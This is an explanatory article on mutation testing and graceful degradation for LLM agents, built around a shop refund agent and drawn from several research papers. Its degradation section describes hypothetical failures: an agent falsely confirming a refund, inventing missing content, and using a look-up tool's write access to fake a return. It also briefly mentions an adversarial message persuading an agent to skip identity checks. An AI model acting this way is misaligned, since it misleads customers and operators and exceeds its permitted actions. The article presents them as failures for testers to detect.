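# Mutation operators for LLM agents: testing robustness by changing prompts, tools, models and context

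## The parts of an LLM agent and the idea of mutation testing

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose its next action and calls software tools to carry it out. A plain chatbot can explain a shop's refund rules, but an agent can also look up the order and pay the refund.

Mutation testing comes from software engineering. A tester makes one small, deliberate change to a program and reruns its tests to see whether any now fail. With an agent, the change may be a reworded instruction, a missing tool, a different model or a shortened conversation. The tester can then check whether the agent still does its job and whether its tests detect the change.

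Agents change often, sometimes without any action by their owners. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for testing agents, opens with an invented but realistic case. On Monday, a support agent sends 93% of tickets to the right department. The model's supplier then updates it without notice, and by Wednesday the figure is 71%. No test fails, and the team learns of the problem from customer complaints. Mutation testing deliberately introduces changes of this kind before they occur in use.

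### One agent and one run

Take a shop's customer-service agent. Its prompt, the standing text that the model receives at every step, contains five instructions:

1. Look up the order before answering any question about it.
2. Verify identity before any refund.
3. Check the policy before promising a refund.
4. Pass any refund above 200 dollars to a human.
5. Tell the customer exactly what you did and what you could not do.

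The agent has four tools: look up order, check policy, issue refund, and pass to a human. Each tool is ordinary software with a name, a short description and a list of the inputs it needs. These are the only information the model has about the tool. The agent's other parts are the prompt, the model, the conversation history, and a layer of ordinary code that sends text to the model, runs the tools and stops the run when the work is done. This layer is the agent's control logic, which many authors call orchestration.

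Suppose a customer writes that a 60-dollar kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The control logic combines the five instructions, the four tool descriptions and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the model. The model responds with a request to call "look up order" with the number 4417. The model cannot open the shop's database itself, so the control logic runs the tool and adds the result to the text: one kettle, 60 dollars, delivery nine days ago, and the buyer's email address.

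The model now receives this longer text and outputs a request for the email address on the order. The customer gives the right one, and the answer is added to the history. On the next pass, the model calls "check policy" for damaged goods, and the tool returns a rule that allows refunds within 30 days. The model calls "issue refund" for 60 dollars, gets back a confirmation number, and writes a closing message telling the customer the money is on its way.

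A trace is the record of such a run. Bhardwaj writes it as a sequence of steps, τ = (s₁, s₂, …, sₘ). Each step records four items: the kind of action (reason, call a tool or respond), the tool if there was one, the output, and the tokens, time or money used. The five steps of the kettle run are three tool calls and two messages to the customer.

The same complaint could produce a different trace on another run, because models usually pick their words partly at random. The agent might check the policy before it asks for the email address, which does no harm. Or it might skip the identity question and pay at once. The closing message could still be word for word the same, and only the trace would show the broken rule. The evaluator, the check that decides whether a run was acceptable, would therefore miss the error if it looked only at the closing message.

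### Mutation testing in ordinary software

A program may pass all its tests because it is sound or because the tests are too weak to expose its faults. Mutation testing distinguishes these cases by deliberately adding faults to the program. *Mutation 2000* (Offutt and Untch) traces the idea to a term paper that Richard Lipton wrote for a class in 1971. The field usually cites *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) as its starting point.

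Huang (2016), in *Mutation for Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the example of a one-line program that returns `a` if `x < y` and `b` otherwise. A mutation operator is a rule for making changes, and this one replaces one comparison sign with another. One of the resulting programs, or mutants, has `x <= y` in place of `x < y`.

Both versions return a when x = 3 and y = 5, so a test with those values doesn't detect the change and the mutant survives. A test with x = 4 and y = 4 kills the mutant, because the original returns b and the mutant returns a. If x were the size of a refund and y a limit, the mutant would treat a refund exactly at the limit as if it were below it, and only a test at the limit would reveal the mistake.

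The same operator makes five mutants of this line, one for each of the other comparison signs. The test with 3 and 5 kills three of them, which gives a mutation score of 3/5. Adding the test with 4 and 4 raises the score to 4/5. A third test, with x = 4 and y = 3, kills the remaining mutant, `x != y`.

In the usual procedure, as Offutt and Untch describe it, the tester first runs each test on the original program and confirms that the output is right. If it is wrong, the test has found a real bug, and the programmer fixes it before going on. The tester then runs the tests on the mutants and writes new tests aimed at the survivors. Some survivors never die, because they give the same output as the original on every input; a change to a line that the program never reaches is a simple case. These are equivalent mutants, and the score leaves them out:

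mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Finding equivalent mutants is slow. Huang cites an estimate that judging a single mutant by hand takes 15 minutes, and a study in which a standard set of 22 operators produced 951 mutants of a 28-line program.

*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) gives two assumptions for why such tiny changes should reveal anything about real bugs, which are often large and tangled. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a program by a capable author is either correct or "close" to a correct one. The coupling effect is that tests good enough to catch simple errors will catch complex ones too.

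Under the first assumption, a program P is either correct or close to a correct program. Suppose P gives the right output on every test, and every program close to P either behaves exactly like P or differs from it on at least one test. A program that differs from P on a test gives a wrong output there, so it cannot be the correct one. The correct program must therefore behave exactly like P, which means P is correct. The coupling effect makes this argument practical, because it lets the tester try a small set of very close programs instead of all the close ones.

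Both assumptions need new evidence for agents. Bhardwaj assumes the coupling effect in a theorem about how much a high mutation score guarantees, but acknowledges that nobody has validated the effect at scale for changes to prompts and tools.

### Agents before language models

Researchers applied mutation testing to agents well before LLM agents existed. Huang worked on mutation testing for Jason, a language in which the programmer writes an agent's starting beliefs, goals and plans as short logical sentences and an interpreter runs the agent from them. Others had already proposed mutation operators for the JADE agent platform and for two related languages, AgentSpeak and GOAL.

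Huang's thesis separates two ways of making a mutant. Syntactic mutation edits the program, while semantic mutation leaves the program unchanged and alters how the interpreter reads it. For example, a program might contain the instructions "if x is below 5, print 0" and "if x is above 3, print 1", in that order. A semantic mutant would treat the second "if" as "else if". Both versions print only 0 when x is 2, but when x is 4, the original prints 0 and 1, while the mutant prints only 0.

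The distinction carries over fairly well to LLM agents. Rewording an instruction edits the text, while replacing the model keeps the prompt the same but changes what interprets it. The analogy is limited because Huang could derive possible misreadings by comparing the documented rules of two agent languages, whereas there are no documented rules for how a new model will interpret "verify identity".

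### AgentAssay's four parts and twelve operators

Bhardwaj defines an agent as a tuple (an ordered list) of four parts, A = (π, T, μ, ω), where π is the prompt, T is the set of tools, μ is the model with its version and sampling settings, and ω is the orchestration logic. The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A mutation operator is a function m that takes an agent A and returns a mutant A′ = m(A) with exactly one of the four parts changed. Changing one part at a time lets the tester attribute any difference in behaviour to that part.

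The twelve operators fall into four classes. In the table, each operator acts on the customer-service agent.

| Class | Operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Synonym substitution | "Verify identity" becomes "Confirm identity" |
| Prompt | Instruction reordering | The identity rule moves from second place to last |
| Prompt | Noise injection | A paragraph on the shop's history appears among the instructions |
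| Prompt | Instruction dropout | The identity rule disappears |
| Tool | Tool removal | "Check policy" disappears |
| Tool | Tool reordering | "Issue refund" moves to the top of the tool list |
| Tool | Tool noise | The description of "check policy" wrongly adds that the tool approves refunds |
| Model | Model swap | A model of similar ability from another company takes over |
| Model | Version downgrade | An older or weaker version of the same model takes over |
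| Context | Context truncation | Only half of the conversation history remains |
| Context | Context noise | Warranty terms for an unrelated product appear beside the refund policy |
| Context | Context permutation | The policy text comes before the order record instead of after it |

One operator can yield many mutants. For this agent, instruction dropout gives five and tool removal gives four. Reordering the five instructions gives 119, and synonym substitution has no natural limit. In Bhardwaj's definitions, the dropout and removal operators pick an instruction or tool at random, so a single dropout mutant has a one-in-five chance of losing the identity rule. A test suite, the set of tasks and checks for judging an agent, might kill that one mutant and still contain no test of identity checks.

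The same label can also cover different changes. In Bhardwaj's paper, a model swap stays within one tier of ability, and a downgrade moves to an older or less capable version. AgentAssay's documentation page *Mutation Testing* illustrates a swap with a move from a large model to a small one, and a version change with a move from a stable version to a preview. A "model swap" result is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names both models.

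Testing a mutant takes more runs for an agent than for ordinary software. The one-line program always returns the same answer to the same input, so one differing output is enough to kill a mutant. Two runs of an unchanged agent can differ even on the same input, so killing a mutant requires a statistical comparison of many runs.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials on five models and three kinds of task, with 750 of the trials labelled as mutation analysis. For those 750, the paper reports average token use, cost and response time, but no mutation scores. The paper's list of operators is a clear and usable proposal, but evidence that any given operator exposes weak tests has to come from other work.

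### Where the parts and the operators fail to match

The prompt, tool and model classes of operator each correspond to a part of the agent. The fourth class, context, contains three operators but is not in the tuple. The tuple's fourth part is orchestration, which has no operators.

Context truncation is not a mutation operator by Bhardwaj's definition, because it shortens the input and leaves all four parts of the agent unchanged. The paper also proposes metamorphic relations, which are rules about how an agent's answers to two related inputs should compare. Under one of these rules, shuffling the retrieved documents should not change the facts in the answer. This is the same change as context permutation, but here a difference in the facts counts against the agent, whereas in mutation testing a difference counts in favour of the test suite.

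This is manageable for a tester, since cutting a conversation in half is a well-defined change. Tracing the cause is harder. The customer-service agent might lose half its history because a customer wrote at great length, or because a programmer changed the code that trims old messages. The model receives the same shortened text either way, but the second case is a fault in the control logic.

The lack of orchestration operators is the more serious gap. Suppose one line of the customer-service agent's control logic ends the run as soon as "pass to a human" succeeds. Without that line, the agent could hand over a 500-dollar claim and then pay it anyway. None of the twelve operators removes the line, so a test suite could kill every mutant they produce and still have no test for this failure. Yet Bhardwaj lists orchestration, along with prompts, tools and models, among the changes after which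 a team needs to check its agent for regressions. The gap matters even more when several agents pass work and permissions to one another.

A slightly wider definition removes the mismatch. An agent's configuration is everything that defines it apart from the task: its prompt, tools, model and control logic. Its context is everything else the model reads at a given step: the conversation history, retrieved documents and tool results. A mutation operator is a rule that makes one defined change to the configuration or the context. This definition covers all twelve of Bhardwaj's operators, as well as changes to the control logic.

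## Testing the agent and testing its tests

A tester can run a mutant to learn either whether the agent copes with a change or whether the agent's tests would detect a fault. The procedure is the same for both purposes, but a good result for one can be a bad result for the other.

Suppose a tester changes "Verify identity before any refund" to "Confirm identity before any refund", and every test still passes. The agent is robust to this change, since it still asks for the email address before it pays the refund. In mutation testing, however, a mutant that passes every test has survived, and surviving mutants lower the test suite's mutation score.

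Tests show a difference only if the mutant behaves differently and the tests notice. Let b be the share of mutants whose behaviour changes in a way that matters, and let s be the share of those that the suite detects. Leaving false alarms aside,

share of mutants killed = b × s

A suite that kills 40% of the mutants could be a strong suite testing a robust agent, where only 40% of the changes did harm and the suite caught them all (b = 0.4, s = 1). It could also be a weak suite testing a fragile agent, where every change did harm and the suite missed 60% of them (b = 1, s = 0.4). Ordinary mutation testing sets b to 1 by excluding equivalent mutants and treating every other change as a fault. That doesn't work for agents, because many of the operators make changes that a good agent should ignore.

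### The conflict within AgentAssay

In the AgentAssay paper, Bhardwaj writes that a well-designed agent should withstand synonyms and reordered instructions but react when an instruction is removed. On this account, the mutation score measures how well a test suite distinguishes meaningful changes from trivial ones. But the formula gives the same credit for killing a synonym mutant as for killing one with the identity rule removed, so a suite could score lower for correctly ignoring harmless rewordings.

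The AgentAssay documentation treats a surviving synonym mutant as a fault in the tests. It explains the survival as "Tests check outputs, not reasoning" and suggests adding tests based on contracts, which are explicit rules for the agent's behaviour. Such tests would not kill the "Confirm identity" mutant. A contract test might require an identity check before every refund, but the mutant still makes that check and would pass. Only a test that failed on a harmless difference, such as the exact wording of the question to the customer, could kill it.

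The two sources also compute the score differently. The documentation divides killed mutants by all mutants, so harmless survivors lower the suite's score. The paper leaves out equivalent mutants, which it defines as those with exactly the same distribution of outputs as the original on every input. Even a mutant that only swaps in a harmless synonym probably doesn't meet that definition, since it will shift the model's wording slightly. In practice, Bhardwaj presumes a mutant is equivalent if a set number of trials shows no significant difference.

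This rule removes harmless synonyms from the score, but it can remove real faults too. In an invented example from the documentation, a suite kills 9 of 20 mutants, for a score of 45%. Two of the 11 survivors are agents that have each lost a tool, and they survive because no test requires either tool. If the equivalence check used the same test scenarios and found no difference for any of the survivors, the score would be 9/9, or 100%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the rule can inflate the score.

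*Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem in ordinary software. Its example is a specification for finding the smallest of three numbers. One program compares the numbers, while another sorts them and returns the first. Both are correct, but they can give different answers for a list of four numbers, so they are not equivalent. A test with four numbers could kill one of them, but it would check behavior that isn't in the specification. Across 22 programs, an average of 36.8% of random changes left all test results unchanged, and the changed programs often still did what their designers intended.

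Some changed programs were even better than the originals, so a difference is not always a fault. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each that still passed the available tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed a held-back test for the planted bug. The definition in the AgentAssay paper nevertheless counts a mutant as killed if its pass rate is significantly higher than the original's, whereas the AgentAssay documentation counts only a significantly lower one.

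### Fixing the expected response before the run

A tester can avoid the conflict by writing down how a good agent should respond to a mutant before running it. The expected response may be no change, a definite change (a particular behaviour appears or disappears) or a graded loss (the agent does worse, by an amount that depends on what the mutation removed). The table applies this to the customer-service agent.

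| Operator | Expected response | If the tests show no difference | If the tests show a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | No change | The agent tolerates the new wording | The agent depends on one wording, or the words differ in meaning |
| Instruction reordering | No change | The agent tolerates the new order | The agent neglects rules in some positions |
| Noise injection | No change | The agent ignores irrelevant text | Irrelevant text distracts the agent |
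| Instruction dropout | Definite change: the required behaviour stops or becomes rarer | No test needs the rule, or something else enforces it | The tests cover the rule |
| Tool removal | Graded loss: tasks that need the tool end in a handover or an honest refusal | No test needs the tool, or the agent has another route | The tests cover the tool, and the trace shows how the agent coped |
| Tool reordering | No change | The agent tolerates the new order | The agent chooses tools partly by position |
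| Tool noise | No change if the tool's replies expose the false description; otherwise a definite change | The agent sees through the error, or no test uses the tool | The agent relies on the false description |
| Model swap | No change in rules kept or tasks completed, though wording may vary | The new model can do these tasks | The prompt suits only the old model, or the new model is weaker |
| Version downgrade | Graded loss on hard tasks, with every rule still kept | The tasks are too easy to separate the versions | The size and kind of loss show whether the weaker version is usable |
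| Context truncation | Graded loss: the agent asks again for missing facts | The tests use short conversations, or the lost half did not matter | The trace shows whether the agent asked or guessed |
| Context noise | No change | The agent ignores irrelevant material | The agent mixes irrelevant material into its answer |
| Context permutation | No change | The agent finds the facts in any order | The agent overlooks facts in some positions |

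In the earlier tool noise example, the reply from "check policy" contains a rule but no approval, so a good agent should still call "issue refund". The expected response is therefore no change. Counting tool noise, eight operators have this expectation and four have a different one.

Suppose the tester makes one mutant per operator, the agent responds to all twelve as expected, and the suite detects every real change. The suite kills four mutants, so the documentation's formula gives 4/12, or 33%, and any score below 50% is labeled weak. A perfect suite for a perfect agent would therefore get the lowest grade, and the suite's score would rise if the agent became more fragile.

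It's better to report two figures. The share of no-change mutants on which the agent's behaviour stays the same measures its robustness, and the share of definite-change mutants that the test suite kills measures how well the tests detect changes. Graded losses need a separate measure.

The two figures still depend on each other. The survival of the "Confirm identity" mutant is evidence of robustness only if the tests can detect a missing identity check. To find out, the tester can delete the identity rule and run the same tests. If the suite kills that mutant, the synonym result counts as evidence of robustness. If it doesn't, the synonym result may show only that the tests can't detect a missing check. The deleted rule works like a positive control in a laboratory, a sample that should give a reaction if the test is working.

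### Checking that the mutant has changed anything

Deleting a rule doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour, because the model may follow it anyway, for example by checking identity without being told to. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) therefore tests each mutant before using it. One coding agent writes tests from a specification, and another edits a prompt until the tests pass. A third, which never sees the tests, then rewrites the finished prompt to produce a particular fault, such as skipping identity checks or revealing personal data on request.

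Each faulty prompt then goes through an activation probe, a separate task designed to trigger the fault. If the fault doesn't appear within five attempts, Rehan leaves the mutant out of the score. Across four agents, 87% of the intended faults took effect, and the test suites killed between 86% and 100% of the resulting mutants. Because the score includes only mutants whose behaviour has been shown to change, it measures only s in the formula above.

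The excluded mutants are also worth reporting. Rehan notes that a failed activation may mean that the intended fault was unrealistic or that the prompt resists it. Resistance would be a finding in the agent's favour, but a mutation score does not include it.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) note in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* that earlier mutation work on language models changed prompts to study the model's robustness, whereas they change the structure of a multi-agent system to study its tests. They count a mutant as killable only if at least one relevant test shows a difference in at least two of three runs. One of their operators deletes all of an agent's prompt text. In 10 of 47 cases, this had no detectable effect on the steps taken or on whether the system completed the task.

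A drawback of this approach is that the largest test suite determines which mutants count as killable, so it always scores 100%. Only the smaller suites' scores are informative. A fault that the largest suite misses is left out of the calculation, as can also happen under Bhardwaj's rule.

Their airline example also shows why a suite needs tests that provoke a fault. The original system forbids the agent that answers common questions from changing a passenger's seat. After the mutation removes this ban, the agent changes seats only some of the time unless the test includes a direct request to do so. In a similar test for the customer-service agent, a customer would demand a refund but refuse to give an email address.

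### Hard cases

Suppose a synonym operator replaces "refund" with "credit" throughout the customer-service prompt. The rules now read "Verify identity before any credit" and "Pass any credit above 200 dollars to a human". On a card statement, a credit and a refund can be the same thing, but in a shop "credit" often means a balance to spend there. The tool is still called "issue refund", so the model could reasonably apply neither rule to refunds.

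If the agent then pays out 500 dollars without checking identity, it has followed its new instructions, but a tester who expected no change would call it fragile. The tester should expect a definite change here, unless this shop uses the two words interchangeably. Someone who knows the shop's terms needs to decide this before the run, because afterwards it is too easy to excuse any failure as a bad synonym. If informed people disagree about the meaning, the mutant should be left out of both figures.

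The effect of deleting a rule can be hard to classify because the agent may contain the rule twice. Rehan gives an example of an identity-checking tool whose description changes from "Verify user identity" to a full instruction to call the tool before any change to an account. With the longer description, deleting the identity rule from the prompt might change nothing. The surviving mutant would show that the agent has a useful backup, and a tester who wanted to examine the tests would have to delete both copies.

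The expected response can also depend on the task. Deleting the 200-dollar rule should make no difference to the 60-dollar kettle but should matter for a 500-dollar claim. The five instructions can safely change places because each states its own condition, such as "before any refund", but moving the second could change its meaning if it began "Then verify identity". So the tester needs to set an expectation for each mutant on each task, using the table's entries only as defaults.

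### Metamorphic relations and other neighbours

Metamorphic testing applies the relations introduced earlier, and it is useful when nobody can say exactly what the right answer is. The tester transforms an input x into x′ and checks that a relation R(A(x), A(x′)) holds between the agent's two responses. There may be no single ideal reply to the kettle complaint, but the decision shouldn't depend on whether the customer writes "cracked" or "broken".

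Bhardwaj proposes four families of these relations. Permutation relations include the earlier rule about shuffled documents and a similar one for the order of tools. Perturbation relations cover small changes and changes in difficulty. For example, a little noise should not alter the verdict. Composition relations apply to chains of agents, where a correct result from the first should lead to a correct final result at an agreed rate. Oracle relations use known properties of the task, such as that tidying code a second time should change nothing. Two of these, using the correct format and staying within a word limit, need only one run, so they are ordinary checks.

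According to Bhardwaj's project page for the software, mutation testing checks whether the tests are sensitive, and metamorphic testing checks whether behaviour stays constant. The paper lists reordering tools and reordering documents under both methods. This is consistent once the tester has set the expected response, because a mutant that is expected to cause no change is in effect a metamorphic test that alters the agent instead of the input.

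An agent that refuses every refund passes any test that checks only whether the agent's behaviour stays the same. Rehan therefore pairs invariance tests with directional tests. Invariance tests paraphrase the customer's message and check that the agent behaves the same way, while directional tests change one relevant condition and check that the result changes. For example, if the kettle arrived 40 days ago instead of nine, the agent should decline the refund under the 30-day rule.

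Other methods make similar changes for different purposes. An ablation removes a part to measure how much it contributes. Deleting "check policy" is an ablation if the aim is to measure how many refunds the agent gets right without it, and a mutation if the aim is to see whether the tests detect the deletion. Fuzzing runs the agent on many random or malformed inputs, such as an order number with thousands of digits, to find crashes and other failures.

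Fault injection is the broadest of these terms. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) classes mutation testing as a fault-injection technique. Engineers also inject faults into running systems, for example by making "check policy" time out, to see whether they recover. In an adversarial attack, someone searches for the change that does the most damage, such as a message that persuades the agent to skip the identity check. A mutation operator follows a rule whether or not the resulting change does harm, so the failure rate under attack is a poor guide to the failure rate under ordinary edits.

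### Panichella and Liem's objection

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, argue that researchers had applied mutation testing to machine learning without settling which part was the program and which part was the test. The two are hard to separate because a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data. They compare training to test-first programming: the training algorithm is the programmer, the model is the program, and the labelled examples are the tests it must pass.

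On this view, an operator that puts wrong labels on training examples changes the tests instead of the program. Panichella and Liem call this test amplification, not mutation testing. Operators that alter a trained model's weights or layers do change the program, but some of them introduce faults that are unlikely to occur in practice. For example, a training algorithm follows a fixed procedure and would never duplicate a layer.

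They also doubt that the two classical assumptions carry over. The competent programmer hypothesis requires a program close to the correct one, but a model that fits its training data perfectly has usually learned the noise in that data too, and even a perfect score on new data doesn't prove that the model behaves as people intend. The coupling effect requires a distinction between simple and complex faults, but training the same model twice on the same data can produce large differences without any mutation.

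The best reply is to measure whether the disputed mutants behave like real bugs. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) did this for 86 real bugs. The study started from the corrected version of each system and made some mutants by changing the data or training code and others by altering the trained model. It then measured how often an input that killed a mutant also exposed the real bug.

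Mutants made before training had the highest median on this measure for 56 of the 86 bugs, with ties counted in their favour. The best operators applied before training had a median of about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the best ones applied after training. So the operators applied after training, which fit the classical definition best, were less realistic. This supports Panichella and Liem's doubts about the realism of changes to trained models, but it weakens the case for rejecting an operator because it changes data. It doesn't settle what is under test, and the systems in the study were not LLM agents.

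Much of the objection is easier to answer for agents. People write the prompt, the tool descriptions and the control logic, and usually revise them in small steps, so these are the program in a fairly ordinary sense. The context is harder to classify. Cutting a conversation in half can simulate either a bug in the control logic, which is a change to the program, or a customer who wrote less, which is a new test. The tester has to decide which it represents before calculating a mutation score.

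Swapping the model fits classical mutation testing least well. Panichella and Liem observe that replacing one trained model with another resembles having a new team rewrite the whole program, and that testing outward behaviour may then make more sense than mutation testing. Likewise, swapping an agent's model can show whether the agent still works, but the change is too large and too poorly understood to represent a specific fault that the tests should catch.

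## What counts as graceful degradation

The customer-service agent can't pay refunds without its refund tool, however good the agent is. Since it is certain to lose some ability, the tester has to judge how well it copes with the loss. Engineers call it graceful degradation when a system copes well.

### From cars to agents

In safety engineering, a system degrades gracefully if it drops less important functions to keep more important ones running, as *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) explains. For example, if one of a car's computers fails, another might stop running the music player to take over the steering software.

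The automotive paper cites two ways to make this idea exact. One is to list every constraint that determines which tasks the system can perform. The other is a utility function, which scores how useful the system still is. Proponents of utility functions argue that a complete list of constraints is hard to write.

An agent needs both constraints and a utility function. A constraint should forbid paying a refund without checking identity, because that is wrong however many customers it pleases. The number of complaints the agent settles is a matter of degree, so it belongs in the utility function.

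An agent therefore degrades gracefully after a change if it meets three conditions:

1. It loses no more ability than the change forces.
2. It says what it could not do.
3. It takes no forbidden action to compensate.

The second condition matters because the agent's own account is often all that the customer sees.

Graceful degradation differs from robustness, which the US standards agency NIST defines as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" (quoted in CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*). An agent without a refund tool can't maintain its performance on refunds, but it can still degrade gracefully.

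### Three ways to fail without a refund tool

Suppose a tester removes "issue refund" and then sends in the complaint about the cracked kettle. The agent looks up the order, checks the customer's email address and finds that the policy allows a refund. It could then do one of three things:

- **Handover:** It tells the customer that it can't issue the refund and passes the case to a human.
- **False confirmation:** It tells the customer that the 60 dollars is on its way.
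- **Back-door payment:** The order look-up tool turns out to have permission to change records as well as read them. The agent uses it to mark the kettle as returned, which triggers an automatic repayment.

An evaluator that compares the shop's final records with those of a proper refund would fail all three, although only the handover is graceful. The first two leave no refund in the records, and the third leaves a record of a return that never happened.

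| Response | Completes the task | Honest about the limit | Takes a forbidden action | Graceful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| False confirmation | No | No | No | No |
| Back-door payment | No | Possibly | Yes | No |

An evaluator that checked only whether the customer received 60 dollars would accept the back-door payment and reject the handover, which is worse than treating them alike.

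The false confirmation is a silent failure, meaning the agent fails while reporting success or without any sign that something is missing. A silent failure doesn't have to include a lie. "Thank you, we have recorded your complaint" might be true, but neither the customer nor anyone at the shop would know that the refund needs attention from someone other than the agent.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research assistant whose search tool returns an error and whose next web page times out. A good agent tries again, switches to another search engine if necessary, and notes in its report that one source was unavailable. A brittle agent might take the error to mean that there were no results, or invent the missing content, and either way the reader could get a report that looks complete.

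Honest failures also differ in quality. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) compares two ways of weakening a formal specification, a precise logical statement of what a system must do. One removes requirements, and the other weakens them in finer steps. The paper also defines when one weakened specification is preferable to another. For the kettle, removing the requirement would mean telling the customer that refunds are unavailable. A finer change would replace "refund now" with "refund after a human approves it". An agent that hands over the case with the order, identity and policy already checked comes closer to the original requirement than one that only refuses.

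### What the tester has to measure

The tester must work out how much loss a change forces before measuring lost ability. Suppose a test suite has 100 tasks, of which 40 need the refund tool. The original agent completes 36 of those 40 and 54 of the other 60, for a total of 90. Once the tool is removed, the 40 refund tasks have no permitted solution, so a graceful agent would still complete 54 tasks.

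excess loss = successes before the change on tasks that remain possible − successes on the same tasks after it

If the agent completes 54 tasks after the change, its excess loss is zero, even though its success rate has fallen from 90% to 54%. If it completes only 41, it has lost 13 tasks needlessly. For example, it might have started handing over customers who only wanted a delivery date.

The tester also needs to vary the severity of the change. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of tasks with the full conversation history and 30% with only a quarter of it. The first agent drops to 70% when it loses a quarter of the history and to 50% when it loses half. The second stays at 90% when it loses a quarter, then falls to 30% when it loses half. Testing only the two extremes would give the agents identical scores, but the second fails abruptly and gives its owner little warning.

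*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) is a benchmark with this kind of grading. It has one scale, ε, for changes to the task and another, λ, for infrastructure failures, and it repeats each task to measure consistency.

To measure honesty, the tester compares the agent's closing message with the trace. A message that promises a refund is false if the trace contains no successful refund. The silent failure rate is the share of failed runs in which the agent doesn't disclose the failure. An agent could bring this rate to zero by ending every conversation with a warning, so the tester should also count successful runs that the agent reports as failures.

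A test should count forbidden actions before and after the change, including those in runs that the evaluator accepted, since an unauthorised payment can look like a success. It should report this count separately from the other measures, because in a combined score, handovers could offset an unauthorised payment.

### The metrics of Rabanser and colleagues

Rabanser and colleagues borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define twelve metrics of agent reliability. They group the metrics under four headings:

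- **Consistency** is how similar the outcomes, steps and costs are when the agent repeats a task. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if half succeed.
- **Predictability** is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Robustness** is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when conditions change.
- **Safety** is how rarely the agent breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

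Robustness is the closest of the four to graceful degradation, and Rabanser and colleagues introduce it by asking whether a system degrades gracefully or fails abruptly. They measure it with three ratios:

R_fault = min(accuracy with tool faults ÷ baseline accuracy, 1)

R_env = min(accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces ÷ baseline accuracy, 1)

R_prompt = min(accuracy with reworded requests ÷ baseline accuracy, 1)

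An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, and one that rises from 80% to 90% scores 1. The robustness score is the average of the three ratios. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness.

Safety has a separate score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the worst violation in those tasks)

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of the overall average because averaging can hide rare disasters, as with an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They instead treat any deterioration in safety as violating a hard constraint.

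This is the right choice, but it only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is also an average. The agent in the paper's example would still score 1 − (0.01 × 1) = 0.99. A count of severe violations, which the paper also reports for one of its benchmarks, is a better guide.

### How they changed conditions for 15 models

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It uses two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and its evaluator compares the final database with the correct one. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

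GPT-4o reworded each task request in five ways, imitating a hurried user with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. "Prompt robustness" here means robustness to changes in the user's request, while the agent's standing instructions stay the same.

The environment changes affected the form of the data but not its meaning. In the airline tasks, a field called `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and an extra layer of labels surrounded each tool's reply. In the fault tests, every tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network errors 15%. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty replies.

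The table summarises the 15 models' scores from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* and the university's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| Ratio | Median, both benchmarks | Range, both benchmarks | Median, GAIA | Range, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62–1.00 |
| Environment | 0.96 | 0.82–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Prompt | 0.87 | 0.76–0.96 | 0.82 | 0.66–1.00 |

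Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully but remain vulnerable to rewording, a result they find counterintuitive. Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. They suggest that an airline request in τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, which limits the harm from a misreading. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps compound the error.

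The evidence on faults is weaker than the scores suggest. According to the paper's pseudocode, the code around each tool retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees any error. The chance of success is 0.3 on the first retry, 0.5 on the second and 0.7 on the third. The share of calls in which a fault reaches the agent is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. In a run with ten tool calls, the chance of at least one visible fault is about 19%. An agent that gave up every time it saw a fault would still complete about 81% as many of these runs as before, for a ratio of 0.81. Ratios close to 1 may mostly reflect the retry code. Whether agents recover from the errors they do see needs a harsher test.

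The main results cover only one level of each kind of change (a 20% fault rate, medium environment changes and one style of rewording), so they can't show whether an agent's performance declines steadily or collapses at some point as the changes get more severe.

The confidence rating comes closest to measuring honesty. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. On τ-bench, all the agents were severely overconfident, and most models' ratings did not help distinguish successes from failures. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. But the rating does not capture what the agent told the customer. An agent could promise a refund and then rate its confidence at 20, which would count as good self-knowledge even though the failure was silent.

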